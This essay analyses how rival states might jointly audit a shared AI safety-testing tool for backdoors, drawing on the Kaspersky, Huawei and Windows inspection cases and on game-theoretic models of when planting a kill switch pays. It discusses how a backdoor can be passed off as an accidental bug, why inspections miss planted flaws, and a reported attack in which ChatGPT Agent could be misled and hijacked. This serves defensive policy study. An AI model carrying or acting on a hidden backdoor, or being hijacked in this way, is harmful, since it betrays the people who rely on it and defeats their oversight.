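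These measures could show that visitors had noticed nothing suspicious in a particular version and that the company had sensible procedures. There is no public report of a visitor finding a backdoor. But in June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, and from updating it there after 29 September.

The department based its decision on Moscow's power over the company and on what antivirus software can do. Antivirus software has deep access to a customer's computer, and its maker can use an update to install malicious code or can withhold a needed one. Kaspersky had offered to let outsiders check its updates and the data it received from American customers, but the department decided that this would not be enough. The department published no evidence of a backdoor, and Kaspersky complained that the department had relied on theoretical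 concerns instead of examining the products.

Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky's program deleted itself from many American customers' computers and installed another company's antivirus software. Kaspersky had arranged this to keep them protected and said it had told them by email, but some were surprised to find a program they had not chosen. The switch was apparently harmless, but it showed that a supplier can completely change what runs on a customer's computer after an inspection.

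### Windows source code in Beijing

Microsoft started showing governments the source code of Windows in January 2003, and China joined the scheme within weeks. At first, according to press reports, governments could read the code but not compile it, so they had no independent way to confirm that it matched the copies of Windows they were buying. Microsoft opened a centre for the scheme in Beijing in 2016.

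China has not published what its inspectors found, so outsiders don't know what the scheme established. The inspections did not stop the government from excluding Windows 8 from its new computers in 2014, or from later trying to replace foreign software altogether. In 2017 Microsoft announced a version of Windows 10 for Chinese government offices. It let officials use their own encryption and manage updates themselves. Microsoft apparently accepted that these customers wanted control over the product as well as a chance to read its code.

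A supplier also takes a risk when it shows its code to a rival, because an inspector who finds a flaw can keep it secret and exploit it. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, American diplomats worried that Chinese security firms with access to Microsoft's code were recruiting hackers. The cable did not show that anyone had used the code in an attack.

### What inspectors cannot settle

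Inspectors can demonstrate a flaw they have found, but they cannot prove that none remain. Suppose a product contains 300 flaws that programmers made by accident and one that a saboteur designed to look like them. Inspectors who find 80 per cent of such flaws have an 80 per cent chance of finding the planted one. If they do, the supplier will repair it with the others and nobody will learn that it was deliberate.

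About 60 accidental flaws would also remain. The supplier knows its own code better than anyone, so it could keep a private list of these flaws and leave them unfixed, with little need to plant any. For the recipient, whether the supplier can exploit a flaw matters more than how it got there.

An inspection also goes out of date. The Huawei centre aimed to examine each relevant product at least every two years. If a supplier issued an update every month, inspectors working at that rate would fully examine about one version in 24. They could focus on the changes, but some of Huawei's patches altered a large part of the product.

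A supplier that is honest when audited may later receive different orders, so the danger from its product can grow without any change to the existing code. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency advised people to replace Kaspersky's software. It warned that a Russian company could be forced to attack its customers, or that others could misuse its products without its knowledge.

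### How a joint audit could run

In a joint audit, experts from both states, or from a third party that both accept, examine a tool together. A neutral third party would be hard to find. Crypto AG's customers, for example, trusted a Swiss company that the CIA secretly owned. No rival states have publicly conducted a joint audit of an AI assurance tool. The procedure in the table is assembled from precedents and has not been tested as a whole.

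| Stage | What the teams would do | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the scope | List the parts to examine and the claims the audit may support | The Huawei centre's annual programme |
| Fix the version | Record a hash of every file, including the model's weights and the test missions, and seal a reference copy for each side | Reference copies in proposals for warhead detectors |
| Build from source | Compile the program on the recipient's computers while both teams watch | The matching of Huawei's code to its products |
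| Test in private | Take copies home and examine them without the other team | Dismantling randomly chosen detectors |
| Report flaws | Tell both sides at the same time, with a short delay for the most dangerous | The Huawei centre's reporting rules |
| Control updates | Install nothing until both teams have examined the changes | Repeated inspections of Huawei's products |

The teams should agree on the wording of a successful result before they begin. They could truthfully say that nobody had found an unexplained function in version 3.2 of the drone-testing program, but not that the program was safe. The recipient should be free to decide what to test within the agreed scope. In 2020 a contractual matter limited which Huawei products the NCSC could choose for testing, and the HCSEC Oversight Board insisted that this must not happen. HCSEC's independence also depended on a letter of authority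 from Huawei, which expired that December before the company had issued a new one. Rival states would do better to employ and pay their own teams.

The supplier should have to show that its source code produces the delivered program before anyone spends months reading that code. The Huawei inspectors did much of their reading before this had been shown. Matching source code to a program does not cover a trained model's weights.

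Private testing lets the recipient try the program on its real drone software, with planted faults that the supplier doesn't know about. The sealed reference copies would also protect the supplier. If the recipient later claimed to have found a trojan, both teams could open the copies and check whether it had been there from the start.

Reporting flaws is more delicate. The Huawei centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance, and did so in 2019. According to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, engineers fixed the problem before anyone could exploit it. In a joint audit, the supplier might use the same program on its own drones, so it would also need protection from any flaw the recipient found. But each report would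 reveal what the reporting side's experts can find. The recipient should therefore be free to reject the tool without giving a reason, which would also spare it from accusing the supplier of sabotage.

The rules on updates would have to cover emergencies. If a dangerous fault appeared, the recipient could stop using the affected part of the program until both teams had examined the repair. The supplier should also keep each update small, because a patch that rewrites half the program would need an almost entirely new audit. The recipient would need the source code, build tools and enough trained people to maintain the program if relations broke down. The NCSC recommended a similar capability for Huawei's existing equipment in case future sanctions stopped the company from repairing it.

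Such work need not be prohibitively expensive for one program. The Huawei centre, with about 40 staff, completed 42 product evaluations and a dozen other studies in 2019, so a routine evaluation took less than one person-year on average. A military would want a much deeper examination, and a trained model would require different specialists.

### Outside evaluators of AI systems

AI companies have let outsiders examine unreleased models and their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI described work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined these with a trick for misleading the AI model could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business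 day. The British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse, with access to versions and internal information that ordinary customers do not get.

This is useful experience of private testing and quick repair, but the company chose what to show and wanted the evaluators to succeed. Both institutes also belonged to friendly governments. An evaluator looking for a backdoor the company had planted would have to assume the company was trying to mislead it.

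National institutes have also tested models together. An international network formed in November 2024 had run three joint exercises by July 2025, in which members compared their methods on the same models, including in different languages and on agent tasks. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China or Russia. CAISI has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it did so alone, using weights anyone could download. There is no public record of American and Chinese government experts examining the same AI system together.

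## Does fear of discovery deter a state from backdooring a tool it shares?

If the recipient of the drone-testing program found a backdoor in it, the supplier would lose a means of sabotage, and the recipient would end the exchange. The recipient and any other state that heard about the backdoor would distrust whatever the supplier offered next. The recipient might also delete the program before it had a replacement, which would bring back the risk of accidents that the supplier had wanted to reduce. A supplier that expects all this may decide that a backdoor isn't worth the risk.

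Fear of discovery may not deter the supplier. The recipient may never find the backdoor, and if it does, the supplier can call the flaw a programming error. A backdoor may also be most useful in a war, when the supplier cares least about its reputation.

### When does a backdoor pay?

A simple model helps to compare these considerations. Let B now be the value to the supplier of a backdoor that works, q the chance that it works when needed, and d the chance that the recipient finds it before then. C is the penalty for being caught, including lost credibility, and S is what the supplier gains from the rival's safer weapons. An honest supplier gets S. A dishonest one gets S + qB on average if the recipient finds nothing, but loses both S and C if the recipient finds the backdoor. Planting one therefore pays when

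(1 − d)qB > d(C + S), or equivalently d < qB / (qB + C + S).

With B = 100, q = 0.3, C = 20 and S = 30, the threshold is 37.5 per cent. A supplier that expects a higher chance of discovery should stay honest. If the penalty rises to 100, the threshold falls to about 19 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the quantities.

The supplier's interest in safety also restrains it. If it gained nothing from safer drones (S = 0), the first threshold would be 60 per cent instead of 37.5.

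The longer a backdoor has to stay hidden, the more likely the recipient is to find it. If the recipient has a 5 per cent chance of finding it each year, the chance that it has been found passes 37.5 per cent in the tenth year. But a supplier that sends regular updates could replace the backdoor with a different one before then.

### Denial and false alarms

Suppose the supplier can pass off half of all discovered backdoors as accidents, and in those cases the recipient lets it repair the program and continues the exchange. The expected penalty halves, and the threshold rises from 37.5 to about 55 per cent. British inspectors found hundreds of flaws in Huawei's products and could not rule out that one was deliberate, so a supplier could plausibly deny a backdoor that looked like a bug.

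Even a recipient that is sure who planted the backdoor may say nothing. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, modelled when a victim is better off tolerating a cyberattack than publicly blaming the attacker. A recipient that quietly stopped using the tool would still deprive the supplier of S, but other states would keep trusting the supplier.

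False accusations weaken deterrence too. Models of imperfect inspection, such as those in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), include the chances of a false alarm and of a missed violation. If the recipient would wrongly accuse an honest supplier 10 per cent of the time, that supplier would lose 5 units on average, and the threshold would rise to about 44 per cent. Some accidental weaknesses in AI models resemble trojans, which makes false accusations more likely.

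### The value of a backdoor in war

Using a kill switch usually reveals it. If the supplier also incurred the penalty of 20 then, the threshold would fall only to about 32 per cent. The penalty might be much smaller, because the two states would already be at war. And if the supplier thought its survival was at stake, it might value the backdoor at 400 instead of 100, which would raise the original threshold to about 71 per cent. Fear of discovery is therefore likely to be the weakest deterrent for the tools that could do the recipient the most harm.

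Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied when a state should use a hidden weakness in a rival's computers. In their model, the state does better to wait if using the weakness would probably expose it, if the weakness would otherwise stay hidden, and if rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. A kill switch in a rival's weapons could easily meet all three conditions.

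In one of their examples, using the weakness is worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units in any given year, with equal probability. Suppose a kill switch works only once, stays hidden until it is used, and loses a tenth of its value with each year's delay. Under their formula, the supplier should wait for a year worth 32. If the recipient's searches had an even chance of finding the unused kill switch each year, the supplier should use it in any year worth 8 or more.

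A search can therefore lead to an earlier attack, as apparently happened with the exploding pagers in Lebanon. Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) reports that Israel had planned to set them off as the opening blow of an all-out war. According to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*, Israel learned on 11 September 2024 that some of the pagers had gone to Iran for inspection. Its leaders met on 16 September to decide whether to "use it or lose it", and the pagers exploded the next day. Both accounts rely mostly on unnamed officials, but they agree that Israel acted because it feared discovery. A recipient would do better to finish its search before putting a tool into service.

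A critic on a University of Kent blog objected that using Axelrod and Iliev's model requires guessing some probabilities and measuring things that cannot be measured. The same objection applies to the threshold above. Either model can show which changes make sabotage more attractive, but not whether a particular state will attempt it.

### Fines, tests and inspections

Researchers have studied how large a penalty must be to deter sabotage of computer chips. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017), a manufacturer hides one of four trojans in a chip, and the buyer can test for only two of them. An undetected trojan does 1, 2, 4 or 12 units of damage, depending on its type. If the buyer finds the trojan, the manufacturer pays a fine. When both sides choose rationally, the manufacturer breaks even at a fine of about 3 units.

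The threshold formula explains this result. A trojan worth V is no longer worth inserting once the chance of finding it reaches V / (V + F), where F is the fine. With a fine of 3, the buyer has to test for the four trojans with probabilities of 25, 40, 57 and 80 per cent. These add up to about 200 per cent, the most that two tests can provide. The buyer must sometimes test for the less harmful trojans too, because a manufacturer that knows the buyer ignores them can insert one safely.

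Saad and colleagues also simulated players who misjudge probabilities, as people often do. The buyer then concentrated on the two most damaging trojans, the manufacturer turned to the smaller ones, and the break-even fine rose to about 4. A recipient that worried only about kill switches could similarly overlook false test reports. However, the damage figures are invented, and the manufacturer in this game cannot choose to sell a clean chip. The model shows when sabotage stops being profitable on average, but it can't be used to estimate how many suppliers would be honest.

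A supplier's clean record might not be good evidence that its next tool is safe either. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) describes another chip game, in which the buyer first learns how the manufacturer behaves. The manufacturer can "play dumb" during this stage and mislead the buyer. A patient supplier could likewise send three clean tools and put a backdoor in the fourth.

Work on inspection games, which began with arms control, is more encouraging. In these models, an inspector with limited resources checks someone who may want to break a rule. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that makes the other party choose to obey. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) explains that an inspector can do better by committing to a plan in advance. A recipient could announce that 40 experts will spend a year examining every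 tool it is offered. It should keep their methods secret so that the supplier can't test its backdoor against them. But it has to convince the supplier that the search will be thorough, because a search can't deter a supplier that doesn't expect it.

### What should the recipient believe after a clean inspection?

Suppose the recipient first puts the chance of a backdoor at 30 per cent. Its inspectors would find one half the time, and they find nothing. By the same calculation as for the earlier suspicion of 20 per cent, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. For a program that only tests drones in a laboratory, the recipient might accept that. Now suppose that the tool is a lock for its nuclear missiles, so a kill switch could cost it its whole deterrent. Say that a serious accident would cost 100 units and the lock reduces the chance of one from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. The lock then saves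 3 units on average, which is a real gain. But if losing the deterrent in a war would cost 1,000 units, and a backdoor would have a 30 per cent chance of working when the supplier needed it, the expected loss is

0.18 × 0.3 × 1,000 ≈ 54 units.

The recipient would break even only if the remaining chance of a backdoor were 1 per cent.

This calculation leaves out deterrence, so the initial 30 per cent could be too pessimistic. An inspection that finds half of all backdoors would deter the first supplier, whose threshold is 37.5 per cent. A recipient that knew what the supplier stood to gain and lose could be less suspicious before the inspection began. But the recipient does not know this, and the same inspection would not deter a supplier that valued the backdoor at 400. Part of the recipient's suspicion is uncertainty about which kind of supplier it faces.

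### What has exposure cost?

A CIA operation in Pakistan is some of the clearest evidence that exposure can ruin a useful programme. In 2011 the agency used a vaccination campaign in Abbottabad as cover to try to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The Guardian revealed this that July, and the Pakistani Taliban used it in propaganda against vaccines.

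*In Vaccines We Trust* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with high support relative to those with low support. This estimate combines the effects of the disclosure and the propaganda that followed it. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann report that parents also became less likely to consult formal health workers when their children were ill. Distrust had spread beyond vaccines, and a backdoor in one testing program might similarly discredit safety testing more generally.

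Exposure also changed the CIA's rules, though slowly. In January 2013 the deans of a dozen American public health schools protested to President Obama. The White House replied in May 2014 that the agency had been barred from using vaccination programmes since August 2013, according to Summers and Morrison's *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign*. Neither the White House in its letter nor the CIA in its statement admitted that the ruse had been a mistake, as iNFOnews notes in *After polio outbreaks, CIA promises never again to use vaccination programs*. The ban covers vaccination and the genetic material obtained through it, so it would not stop the agency from altering a safety tool.

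Dual EC, the random-number standard with a suspected backdoor, harmed the NSA more directly. In 2014 the United States proposed two of the NSA's encryption methods, Simon and Speck, as international standards. Experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, feared that the NSA knew how to break them. "I don't trust the designers," said the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman, according to *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a 2017 Reuters report in iTnews. The Americans dropped the weakest versions, but the standards body rejected the rest in April 2018.

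Nobody has publicly shown that Simon or Speck contains a backdoor. If neither does, the NSA had an honest proposal rejected because of its earlier conduct, as proponents of the deterrence argument would expect. But the penalty was limited, since the same organisation approved both methods for radio-frequency tags that November, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The penalty also came only after Edward Snowden's leaks, and officials who had expected the truth about Dual EC to stay secret would have given little weight to that risk.

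Other exposures did more harm to third parties than to the agencies responsible. The Crypto AG scandal hurt Switzerland, and the Iraq scandal hurt the UN inspectors. In Lebanon, the attackers even wanted their victims to know. A former Israeli agent quoted by Fortune (2024) said Israel wanted people there to feel vulnerable and had "already moved on to the next thing." Israel had no exchange with Hezbollah to protect, so C and S were close to zero.

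The record of nuclear treaties gives deterrence more support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that under the ratified American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties with verification measures, neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than it was allowed. Fear of discovery may explain this, but the two governments may have had little wish to cheat anyway. A large missile force would also be harder to hide than a few lines of code.

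### Do the officials and the spies want the same thing?

The model treats the supplier as one decision-maker, but the people who plant the backdoor may not be those who would bear the penalty. An arms control office that offers the drone-testing program wants the safety benefit, S, and its diplomats would have to face the recipient after a discovery. An intelligence agency gets most of the credit for B. If the agency ignored S and counted only a penalty of 5 to itself, the threshold would rise from 37.5 to about 86 per cent.

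The vaccination ruse is an example of this split. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *White House Pledges End to Phony Vaccination Programs* reports that after the ruse became public, public health workers in Pakistan were murdered, vaccination efforts stopped and polio cases rose. The CIA's search for bin Laden was already over by then, so none of this harmed it.

Interests can differ within a single agency. The NSA said it had designed Simon and Speck to protect sensitive American government equipment. But Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA division that defended such equipment, told Reuters that his unit had not developed them and that there were "probably some legitimate questions" about whether anyone needed them.

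A head of government could bring these interests together by requiring their own approval for any change to a shared safety tool. The leader would then have to weigh S and C against B. But the recipient could not check that the rule was being followed, and a leader preparing for war might approve the backdoor.

### Making honesty credible

A supplier could use the same tool on its own weapons. If the recipient had access to the copy in use, it could compare hashes to confirm that the programs matched. A crude kill switch would then endanger the supplier too, because a recipient that discovered it could use it against the supplier's drones. A backdoor that responds only to a secret key, as in the cryptographers' constructions, would pose little risk to the supplier unless the key leaked. The supplier could also run the shared program for show and rely on another for its real decisions. The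 NSA said that Simon and Speck were meant for American equipment, but the German, Japanese and Israeli delegations were not persuaded and continued to vote against them.

Alternatively, each state could supply the other with a tool, so that a supplier caught cheating would also lose the tool it received. If that tool were worth 30 units, the threshold would fall from 37.5 to about 27 per cent. This exchange works poorly if one side has nothing the other needs, or is much worse at finding backdoors. If both sides cheat, a crisis could also become more dangerous, because each would be tempted to use its backdoor before the other found it or struck first.

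The two states could also agree on penalties in advance. For instance, each could leave a large deposit with a third country and forfeit it if the other proved it had planted a backdoor. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery and the other figures unchanged, C would have to be 240, more than twice the value of the backdoor. If the chance of discovery were 50 per cent, the loss of S alone would be enough and no deposit would be needed. Penalties are therefore most necessary where inspection is weakest, but the recipient will also find it hardest there to prove that a backdoor exists.

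Someone would have to judge the recipient's proof of a backdoor. The recipient might have to reveal how it found it, and the supplier could answer that the flaw was an accident or that the recipient had planted it to collect the deposit. Sealed reference copies would help settle whether the recipient planted the flaw, but the states could still disagree about intent. They could avoid that dispute by making the supplier pay for any serious hidden function, deliberate or not. An honest supplier would then have to pay for its programmers' mistakes, and might prefer not to share the tool.
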